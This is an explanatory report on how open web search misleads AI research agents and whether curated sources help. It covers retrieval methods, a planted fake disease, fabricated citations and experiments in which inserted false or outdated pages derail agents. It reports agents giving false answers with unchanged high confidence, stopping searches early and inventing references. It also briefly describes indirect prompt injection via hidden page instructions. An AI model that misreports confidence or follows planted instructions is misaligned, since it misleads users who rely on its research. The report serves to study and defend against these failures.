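# How open web search can mislead AI research agents, and whether curated sources help

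## How research agents search, and how their sources can be limited

A research agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It takes a question, plans the work, calls tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and uses the results to reach a conclusion. A deep research system is a research agent that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the best-known of these systems search the open web, meaning any page a general search engine returns, so their conclusions rest partly on pages that nobody has checked.

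Suppose a medical researcher asks an agent whether a common blood-pressure drug lowers the risk of dementia, and uploads a file of patient records. The agent has to find the published evidence, decide how to analyse the records, run the analysis and write up an answer. A false, outdated or one-sided web page can affect every one of these steps, including running the analysis, which looks like pure calculation.

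### From retrieval to deep research

A language model stores a lot of knowledge in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That knowledge is hard to inspect and stops growing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) connected a model to a searchable store of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model receives them with the question before answering.

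Their store was a vector database, an index that holds each passage as a list of numbers (a vector), so that a search can find passages close in meaning to a query. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One neural network turned each passage z into a vector d(z), another turned the question x into a vector q(x), and the retriever ranked passages by how well the two vectors matched:

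p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

An older keyword index ranks passages by the words they share with the query. On a standard set of factual questions, the system got 44.0% of answers exactly right with the vector method, compared with 31.8% with keywords. Keywords did slightly better on short claims full of names, which the system had to check against Wikipedia. Both methods score passages for relevance and don't check whether they are true.

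The same paper gives an early demonstration of how much a model's answers depend on the source pool, meaning all the documents the search tool can return. The researchers listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model about them using a Wikipedia index from each date. With the matching index, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 index, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Present-day models know far more without searching, so changing the index would probably affect their answers less on facts this famous, but they have less knowledge of their own to use on a narrow medical question.

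OpenAI replaced the fixed store with the live web a year later. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser connected to the Bing search engine. The model learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked one. Human judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The instructions called for trustworthy references, and Bing did some filtering, but the model still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and in one case it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

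Commercial systems arrived at the end of 2024. Google launched Deep Research in its Gemini assistant on 11 December. In *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) described a system that searches, finds something of interest and starts a new search based on what it has learned. OpenAI followed in February 2025 with a product that worked on a question for 5 to 30 minutes and could draw on hundreds of sources. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI listed as one limitation that the product might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumors. The models have improved a great deal since, but the basic procedure is much the same.

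### The search loop, step by step

The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a research agent's work into planning queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer. The agent repeats this cycle many times before it writes a final answer.

In the dementia example, the agent begins by splitting the question into smaller ones, such as whether any trial has tested the drug against dementia, what studies of ordinary patients find, and which differences between patients could distort a comparison. Some agents write all their sub-questions at once, while others use earlier results to write each new one. The second approach suits research better, since a good second question usually depends on the first answer, but Shi and colleagues warn that noise and errors can build up over the turns. If the first page presents the drug as protective, the agent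 may next search for how it protects, and the results will tend to be pages written on the assumption that it does. Both Google and OpenAI let the user edit the plan before the search starts, but the user has no sources to inspect at that stage.

Next the agent sends its queries to a search engine and gets back a list of titles, addresses and snippets, the few lines of text under each title. The simplest systems pass these results straight to the model. More elaborate ones have a separate tool for opening pages. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), an experimental agent, one tool submits queries to Google and another opens pages, but only those whose addresses appear in the search results. *AgentScope 1.0* (2025), a toolkit for building agents, combines broad reading across many queries with close reading of a few selected pages. The agent therefore chooses its evidence largely by title and snippet,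 before it has seen how a study was done. A trial on the fifth page of search results will probably never reach the model.

A web page is usually too long for an agent to keep in full. Shi and colleagues describe several ways to shorten the material: rank the documents and pass on only the best few, summarise each one, or strip out the page's code. Filtering helps because irrelevant or misleading text easily leads models into errors, though a strict filter can discard correct information. The agent keeps the result as notes and passes them to its next step.

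WebGPT shows how little may carry over from one step to the next. When the model quoted a passage, the system stored the extract, the page title and the domain name. Each new action started with a fresh context, so a written summary was the model's only memory of what it had done. MEM1, a later design in the survey, condenses its findings into a compact state after every step and discards everything else. In the dementia example, a note might record that patients on the drug developed dementia less often, and name the journal. But the study may have compared healthy patients with frail ones, or the journal may have retracted it. If the note leaves that out, later steps can't allow for it. Some systems can revise or delete a stored fact when a newer one contradicts it, but only if the search finds the contradicting document.

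The notes also shape the data analysis. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), its agent can read a user's files and analyse data by writing and running Python code. Analysing the patient records means choosing which patients to exclude, which characteristics to adjust for and how long to follow people. An agent that has read a misleading page may choose differently, and its result will look as if it came from the records alone.

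Finally, the model writes a report from its notes. WebGPT wrote its answer using only the question and the quotations it had stored. Citations let a reader trace each claim to a page, which is an advantage over an answer from memory. But the page may still be unreliable, and Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make answers look more authoritative and so encourage people to rely on them too much.

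### Degrees of source control

One way to reduce the risk is to change which sources an agent can search. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for search agents, contrasts two ends of the range, fixed collections and the open web. A typical RAG system searches a fixed collection managed by its developers, who can find and remove a bad document before anyone asks a question. An agent on the open web depends on a search company's ranking, which its developers do not control, and an unreliable page can appear in the middle of a task.

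Some settings in between are now ordinary product features. In February 2026, OpenAI added an option to restrict searches to trusted sites. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a user can enter a list of websites and either limit the search to them or give them more weight while keeping the rest of the web available. The user can also supply files or connect other data services.

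| Setting | What the search can return | Coverage | Freshness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Any page in the search engine's index | Widest | Often up to the day | Varies from page to page |
| Preferred sites | Any page, with more weight on listed sites | Almost as wide | Often up to the day | Depends on how strongly the preference works |
| Trusted-site list | Only pages on listed domains | Ends where the list ends | As current as the listed sites | Someone has judged the site, though not each page |
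| Curated corpus | Only documents that people or fixed rules have selected | Narrowest | Dates from the last update | Someone, or some rule, has judged each document |

Telling a model to prefer certain sites limits its sources much less than enforcing a list of them, which the research literature calls whitelisting. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. They put a list of trusted domains into the model's instructions but did not enforce it. Only 21% of the model's citations went to listed domains with the list, compared with 12% without it. These figures show how closely the model followed the list, not how good its sources were, since a page off the list can still be reliable. An enforced list is applied by the search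 tool itself, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The same study used 287 questions to compare open web search with a curated corpus of about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs found that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the corpus answers. When the corpus had nothing suitable, the model usually gave a disclaimer instead of guessing, which may be better for a public service. Among the answers that addressed the question, the reviewers considered 87% of those from the corpus publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. This last result is only suggestive, because the two sets of answers did not cover the same questions.

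Reviewers also objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, mostly because they thought it untrustworthy. The figure for the corpus was 6%, but the two rates are not comparable because reviewers could mark a corpus article only as outdated. The corpus had not been updated for 13 years while the debate moved on, so a regularly updated collection should leave fewer questions unanswered. The trade-off seems real, but the lack of updates accounts for much of its size here.

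For the dementia question, the open web offers last week's trial along with supplement advertisements and news stories about studies that later failed. Limiting the search to a list of medical journals and drug regulators removes the advertisements, but the journals' sites still carry old papers that newer work has overturned. A corpus of reviewed clinical guidelines could exclude those too, but it might predate the trial that settles the question. In *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper on what scholars need from such systems, Jaradeh and Auer recommend that an agent start with curated services such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, or with a list of peer-reviewed journals, and turn to other material only afterwards. They also point out that agents cannot get past paywalls and so rely too much on free material. An agent may therefore be unable to read articles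 even from journals on its trusted list.

### Unreliable pages, planted pages and hidden instructions

Unreliable material on the web includes outdated medical advice, weak studies, advertising and sites that publish shallow text for ad revenue. Most of it has nothing to do with AI. Such a document can mislead an agent just by looking credible and supporting a false conclusion, and these ordinary errors are the main concern.

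Other pages are written to deceive. Einarsson and colleagues recount how a journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page, and mainstream AI assistants repeated it as fact within a day. Such a page presents an agent with much the same problem as an honest mistake, because in both cases the agent has to decide how far to rely on a plausible text. Experiments with planted pages are therefore informative about ordinary errors too, with the advantage that the experimenter knows exactly which page is false. They measure what happens once an agent encounters such a page, but provide little evidence of how often it would encounter one.

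This report does not cover indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a page contains hidden instructions that the model may follow, such as an order to recommend a certain product whatever the user asked. Dong and colleagues test this attack but class it as adversarial, separately from misinformation, bias and advertising. The remedy is to keep commands separate from the text the model reads, but an agent with a perfect defence against injection could still repeat a false claim about the blood-pressure drug.

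## How unreliable material enters search results

A search engine picks a few pages from an enormous index in a fraction of a second, so it can't check whether each page is true and relies on things it can measure. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the words of the query, the page's relevance and usability, the source's expertise, and the user's location and settings. Of these, the source's expertise comes closest to reliability.

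Popularity also affects ranking. According to Stan Ventures, a search-marketing company, a Google engineer testified in a US antitrust case that ranking draws partly on links from other pages, user behaviour, a quality score and a popularity signal from the Chrome browser. Links and visits show that people found a page worth linking to or opening, which is weak evidence that its claims are true. A claim about a common drug, for example, can attract links because it is surprising.

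A standard RAG system is cruder and goes by similarity in meaning alone. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied that similarity by a second number, λ(s), which depends on how reliable they assumed each type of source s to be:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Suppose a supplement seller's page has a similarity of 0.9 to a question about the blood-pressure drug, and a clinical guideline has 0.7. Ranking by similarity alone puts the seller first. Multiplying similarity by a weight λ, set at 0.5 for sellers and 1 for guidelines, changes the scores to 0.45 and 0.7 and puts the guideline first. On a collection of 120 health documents, this kind of weighting raised precision among the top five results from 48% to 72%. The test was small, and low-credibility sources were easy to recognise because the documents carried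 labels that pages on the open web seldom have.

*DeepStress* (2026), a stress test for search agents, distinguishes three properties of a source: relevance (whether it addresses the query), trustworthiness (whether its style, structure and URL look credible) and factuality (whether its claims are correct). A search engine can estimate relevance well and detect some signs of trustworthiness, but judging factuality requires outside evidence, which is roughly what the user asked the agent to find.

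AI systems don't often cite openly disreputable sites. In the tests in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), the AI search engine Perplexity did best, with an average source credibility of 86% and a non-credible share of 0.7%. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades publishers on factual reporting. Bing's sources had the best ratings, and most of the AI search engines, though not ChatGPT or Gemini, fell between Bing and Google. But ratings like these apply to whole sites, so a false paper on a respectable server would still count as credible.

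The choice of search tool also affects the quality of answers and references. In a *SourceBench* (2026) experiment, a DeepSeek model did better on both with a search tool called Gensee than with one called Tavily. A reasoning version of the model partly made up for the weaker tool by detecting that the results missed some of the user's requirements and searching again. A false claim is harder to detect than a missing topic because the results still look complete.

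### Outdated, commercial, unreviewed and machine-written pages

Some unreliable pages were accurate when written but are now out of date. Google gives freshness more weight for current news than for dictionary definitions, so it may not favor recent pages when the question is about a long-established drug. An old page has also had years to collect links, which can help it rank. The agent may then receive an undated extract containing advice that a later trial overturned.

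Commercial health pages outnumber research articles. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, contrasted 150 million search results on treatments for dark circles around the eyes with roughly 100 indexed articles. Search engines' totals are very rough, but even a much smaller imbalance would make the research hard to find. Companies selling treatments also have good reason to use the words that customers search for, and ranking by relevance favours pages that contain those words.

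Preprints are papers that researchers post online before peer review, the check by outside experts that most journals require. They often contain the newest results, so an agent that ignored them would miss a lot. They look much like journal articles, with an abstract, a reference list and a permanent identifier. The server Preprints.org labels its papers as not peer-reviewed, but an agent may leave that label out of its notes.

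Language models now write some of the web pages that AI agents search. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the pages that four AI search engines cited when answering 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions. The detector can make mistakes, and AI-generated pages can be accurate. But an agent that finds the same claim on several such pages may treat them as independent confirmation, even if they all repeat an error from one source.

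People can also seed user-generated pages with false claims to influence what agents report.

### Bixonimania, a disease that researchers invented

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition to see whether language models would filter out false medical information. They called it bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server. The first post appeared on 16 March, and the preprints on 26 April and 6 May.

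The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that recognises the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy. The text calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, the funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and one reference is labelled "Fictional Reference". The preprint also gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), has a full title ending in "an RCT with an r-BS design", and its lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

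Chatbots were repeating the claim by April 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 news report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described symptoms, the models first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

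When a question named the disease, ranking could do little to help, because the word was new and practically every page that matched it came from the team. The questions about symptoms are more worrying, because there the fake pages had to compete with real medical ones.

The claim also reached a journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published a study of dark circles in 250 patients by Banchhor and colleagues. Average screen time rose with severity, from 3.1 hours in mild cases to 6.6 in severe ones. In discussing screen time, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. The invented disease helped make a correlation look like part of a known mechanism. From then on, even an agent restricted to peer-reviewed journals could have found bixonimania in one, and Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made language models more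 likely to treat the disease as real.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. In the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editor-in-chief attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, almost two years after posting it.

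It is harder to tell how the claim got into any particular answer. Osmanovic Thunström mostly attributes it to training data, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, but she also mentions live internet access. The earliest answers probably came from live search, since developers usually collect training data months before they release a model and the word had existed for only a few weeks. By 2026 the claim could have come from either source. A chatbot may also have gone along with a question that assumed the disease was real. An experimenter could test these explanations by asking the same questions with search on and off, and then asking about a second invented disease that has no web pages.

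The chatbots' answers are also single examples, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate, and the same chatbot could change its answer. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* in March 2026 was that bixonimania was probably made up, but its answer a few days later was that the disease was real. The case still shows that a handful of pages with plain signs of a hoax could get an invented disease into medical answers and a journal article.

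### References to papers that do not exist

Language models are also a source of invented references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and the model with the lowest rate declined to answer about half the time. The rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. These figures don't apply to research agents, which can search for real records.

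In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many hallucinated references end up in the scientific literature. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. A program looked up each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside items that were not academic references, such as news stories, and corrected titles that the program had misread. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar resolved some of the rest.

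Real references can fail all these checks too, because of formatting errors or obscure journals. The researchers therefore took the unmatched share from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as a baseline, and attributed the later excess to language models. If u(t) is the unmatched share in month t, u₀ the baseline and N(t) the number of references, the estimate is roughly:

invented references in month t ≈ (u(t) − u₀) × N(t)

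This method gives a total without deciding whether any single reference is fake. The results for August 2025 were:

| Collection | Estimated share of references that were invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues put the total number of invented references for 2025 at 146,932, assuming the trend continued to December. They infer the link to language models from timing, but they also found higher rates in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use. Most of the affected papers had only a small proportion of unmatched references, so excluding a few obviously bad papers would not solve the problem. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared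 in journals, 85.3% of those references remained.

A second audit, led by Topaz, arrived at much lower numbers. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, the team checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access collection and identified 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 articles. That count covers just over three years, yet the estimate by Zhao and colleagues for August 2025 alone is twice as high. Topaz's team counted only references it could identify as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated the whole excess over the baseline. The scale is therefore uncertain, but both audits found that the sharpest rise started in mid-2024. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the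 second audit found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

An invented reference has no text for an agent to read, but the agent can still treat it as evidence. Suppose a published paper states that the blood-pressure drug protects against dementia and cites a trial that never took place. An agent that finds the paper may copy the sentence and its citation, and the claim then appears to rest on a trial. If the agent looks up the trial's title, it may find a match, because scholarly search engines create entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar for publications that don't exist. Their audit accepted a title as valid when Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it would have accepted an invented title that enough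 authors had copied.

Neither audit measured how often agents pick up these references. Some have already spread among human authors. The second audit found that other articles had cited some of the fabricated works, and that some appeared in systematic reviews, which survey all the studies on a question and inform clinical care. So far, it looks less common for models to learn invented references in training and repeat them. In the test of 26 models, 50 of the 69 passages had carried an invented reference in print, but the models' answers rarely resembled it and they mostly made up new ones. Topaz and colleagues suggest that models should fetch complete records from a database instead of writing references from memory. This would help only to the extent that the database keeps out papers that don't exist.

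## How one false or outdated search result changes an answer

Researchers measure the effect of a bad search result by asking an agent the same question with and without that result and comparing the answers. Most of these experiments use agents that answer one question after a few searches, because a short answer is easy to mark as right or wrong.

### One false article in an invented web

This comparison is hard to run on the real web, where nobody knows how many pages are false and a model may have learned the answer in training. *The Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) uses four small generated webs instead. For each web, a language model invented the topics, the true facts about them, and roughly 20 websites, including news sites, research sites, blogs and conspiracy sites. It then wrote thousands of dated articles that cited one another. The researchers made 43% of the sites unreliable,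 so even an ordinary search could return invented statistics and studies.

Every question had an exact answer in the facts behind the articles. The researchers had a strong model try the questions without search and discarded those it got right, so that agents could not succeed from memory. That left 587 questions.

Agents could search and open articles without limit, but had to finish with an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 100%. In the ordinary condition, search results were ranked by relevance. In the adversarial condition, the researchers added one article at the top of the results for the agent's first search. This article contradicted the true answer with detailed invented evidence, while all the true articles remained available. Each model tried every question ten times, giving 5,870 answers per condition.

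| Model | Correct, ordinary results | Correct, false article first | Tool calls, ordinary results | Tool calls, false article first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

GPT-5, the best model, lost almost three-quarters of its correct answers. Two smaller models, o1-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever searched and scored close to zero in both conditions.

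People scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% when the false article came first. They answered only a small sample of questions from one of the four webs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the questions were clearly still answerable with the false article present. Even without the false article, people did far better than GPT-5. More than half the questions asked for a comparison or a timeline, which requires combining several articles, and GPT-5 once made 162 tool calls on a timeline and still got the order wrong.

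### Why agents do not search further

When two sources conflicted, the agents did not look for more evidence, as a careful researcher would. Their number of tool calls, which include both searches and opened articles, stayed almost constant, even though there was no penalty for searching more. Shah and Ozgur suggest that the models learned in training to read the top result and then answer, which works well as long as search results are reliable. They also suspect that models treat a high rank as a sign of quality.

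The experiment can't confirm the suspicion that rank mattered, because the false article was always the top result. Dong and colleagues put an unreliable page at the end of the results and it still misled many agents, so a high rank isn't necessary. The false article's content may matter more, since it addressed the exact question in detail, while the truth was often spread over several pages.

Confidence hardly fell either. Shah and Ozgur measured it with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts a model's N answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group b by its number of answers n:

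ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

If a model is overconfident in every group, adding this error to its accuracy gives its average confidence. For o1, the sum is about 73% in both conditions, although its accuracy fell from 39% to 8%. For GPT-5, it is about 95% without the false article and 82% with it. GPT-5 may therefore have become a little less sure, but a confidence of 82% would still mislead users, because fewer than one in five of its answers were right.

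*DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models on 100 business questions and traced what they retrieved. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, so the agent has to work it out from certificates and delivery records. The researchers added a short trade review that named the wrong supplier. Over the 100 questions, adding one document of this kind cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%.

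Here the agents searched less when the false document was present. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1. It found at least one true record in every run, but it collected a complete set of records in only 16 runs, compared with 45 without the false document. When the researchers gave it all the records together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. GPT-5.4 could reject most of the false claims when it had all the evidence, but it usually stopped searching before it had collected it all. In a few runs that the researchers read closely, it had already retrieved a record that refuted the false answer and gave that answer anyway.

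The paper includes a simple model of why stopping early does so much damage. Suppose that refuting a false claim takes m pieces of evidence, that each search finds one, and that the agent stops with probability s before each search. Even if it always answers correctly once it has all m pieces, its chance of giving the false answer is:

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent has a one-in-five chance of stopping before it finds each of four pieces of evidence, it has a 59% chance of stopping before it finds them all. A larger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops before it uses the budget up. In the dementia example, an agent that reads that the drug was protective in a trial might need to find the trial's registration, its published results and a later retraction before it could reject the claim.

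Agents that read charts on web pages behave similarly. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) compared runs on accurate and misleading charts for nine models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. The models took on average only 0.05 to 0.44 more steps when the chart was misleading.

### One unreliable page among real results

For SAFESEARCH, a language model wrote 300 test cases, each with a harmless question, an unreliable page and a harmful outcome the page might cause, such as a particular false claim in the answer. Dong and colleagues added the page to the real Google results from the agent's first search and counted how often the outcome occurred. They kept a test case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced the harmful outcome with the page but not without it. This check ties the outcome to the page, but it also selects pages that have already misled one model. The failure rates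 are useful for comparing agents but, as Dong and colleagues point out, do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

The differences between agents were very large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, 4.6%, in a design that let it decide when to search. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest, and its rate depended heavily on the design around it:

| Design, with GPT-4.1-mini | Failure rate, all cases | Failure rate, misinformation cases |
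|---|---|---|
| One search, using the user's exact words | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Model decides when to search | 77.8% | 90.6% |
| Deep research prototype | 57.4% | 77.2% |

The rates for all cases include hidden instructions, which agents resisted better than they resisted plausible false claims.

The deep research prototype seems to owe its advantage mainly to searching more. When GPT-4.1-mini chose when to stop searching, raising its limit from three searches to nine left its failure rate at about 74%. When the researchers forced it to use every search, it failed 50% of the time with three searches and 37% with nine. The deep research prototype failed more often than that, at 46%, with nine forced searches. Further searches add better pages alongside the bad one and let the model compare them. The agents in *The Synthetic Web* and *DRNOISE* could also have compared pages, but mostly didn't.

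Dong and colleagues also looked at real search results, without adding anything to them, to get a rough idea of ordinary use. About 4.3% of the top results for typical questions came from content farms or similar sites. The researchers then gave an agent 1,000 obscure health questions with no settled answer, both with and without search. Search changed the answer from yes to no, or the reverse, in 46 cases. Some of these changes may have been improvements or chance, but the researchers found that many moved towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment after the agent read anecdotes and other weak sources. The agent used Qwen3-8B, and a stronger model would probably do better.

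### Outdated facts and unopened pages

A search result that was once true can also mislead. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after mid-February 2026, including athletes' clubs, company executives and clauses on drug labels. The models had finished training before the changes, so anything they had learned about these facts was out of date.

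The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's own web search. Luna searched every time, but in 53.6% of cases it answered from the snippets without opening a page. In one case the researchers gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed that Chriss held the post, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

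Such errors were fairly rare. Luna got 93.5% of plain questions right, and when it had to judge whether a statement was accurate, search raised its score from 55.7% to 97.5%.

Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of freely downloadable models the same saved list of ten results for each fact. The share of answers based on snippets alone ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Luna's share dropped to 9.9%, so reliance on snippets depends on the search tool as well as the model. Answers from snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Part of that gap may come from differences between models, since the weakest one also opened the fewest pages.

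A more direct test used 50 outdated claims about athletes who had changed clubs. Google's Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the claims when it had to find the evidence itself, and in all 14 cases it opened no page. When the researchers put the athlete's Wikipedia page into the prompt, it accepted none. Qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49. The researchers then estimated which club the model favoured at each internal layer, to see why it might read the right page and still give the old answer. In Qwen3-8b's failures, the model came to favour the new club in the upper layers, then switched to the old one just before the output. The page had affected the model's computation, but not enough to override the outdated claim already in the prompt.

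Walters and colleagues compared each current drug label with an archived version from before the models' training cutoff and chose a clause that was new. Search snippets contained the new clause for only 5 of the 62 label changes, compared with 34 of 47 for athletes' new clubs. An agent that searches for a new warning on the blood-pressure drug but doesn't open the label will therefore almost never see the warning. No snippet contained the old wording either, so the agent has to rely on memory or admit that it can't tell. The researchers do not give a separate error rate for labels, and the worst rates they report are for sports.

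Old pages do less harm than false ones, probably because their dates show that they are old. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of 144 questions correctly when it received only the right pages. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when the researchers also added pages on similar but different questions, such as a page about a national record when the user asked about the world record. It fell to 43.1% when they then added invented claims and old articles with new dates, and to 34.0% when they also hid the web addresses.

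Hu and colleagues also swapped the dates and web addresses between right and wrong pages without changing the text. Swapping dates lowered the score by 7.3 points and swapping addresses lowered it by 23.6, so the model relied heavily on where a page appeared to come from. *DRNOISE* found a similar effect with GPT-5.4. A false claim replaced a previously correct answer 84% of the time when it came from a trade review and 54% of the time when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post. Presenting the claim as an official audit made it no more persuasive than the trade review.

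### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

Consumer chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true, and in mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

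On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To pass the strict scoring, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. All six chatbots rejected the premise of a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It presented the story as a French magazine's reporting and warned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

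NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, this time counting a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did nothing to challenge the story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. Even so, the chatbots failed less often. The short AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links below them, although Google's did well and Bing's mostly failed. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some "failed" answers gave useful context. With only 15 stories, the ranking of individual products is uncertain.

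The quarter of answers that failed NPR's test is close to the rate in an earlier audit. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The stories and scoring differed, so the two figures don't show a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rate of 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. By August 2025, the chatbots answered every question instead of declining some, and web search had made them more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

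### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the 75% success rate on propaganda and the 18% in an invented web probably comes from which other pages were available. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the NPR test, and many news organisations correct false stories about a major war. In *The Synthetic Web*, no article rebutted the false one, because the researchers added the false article after generating all the others. *DRNOISE* tested how much a correction helps by replacing some of the indirect records with a report that stated the true answer directly. With the false document still present, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100.

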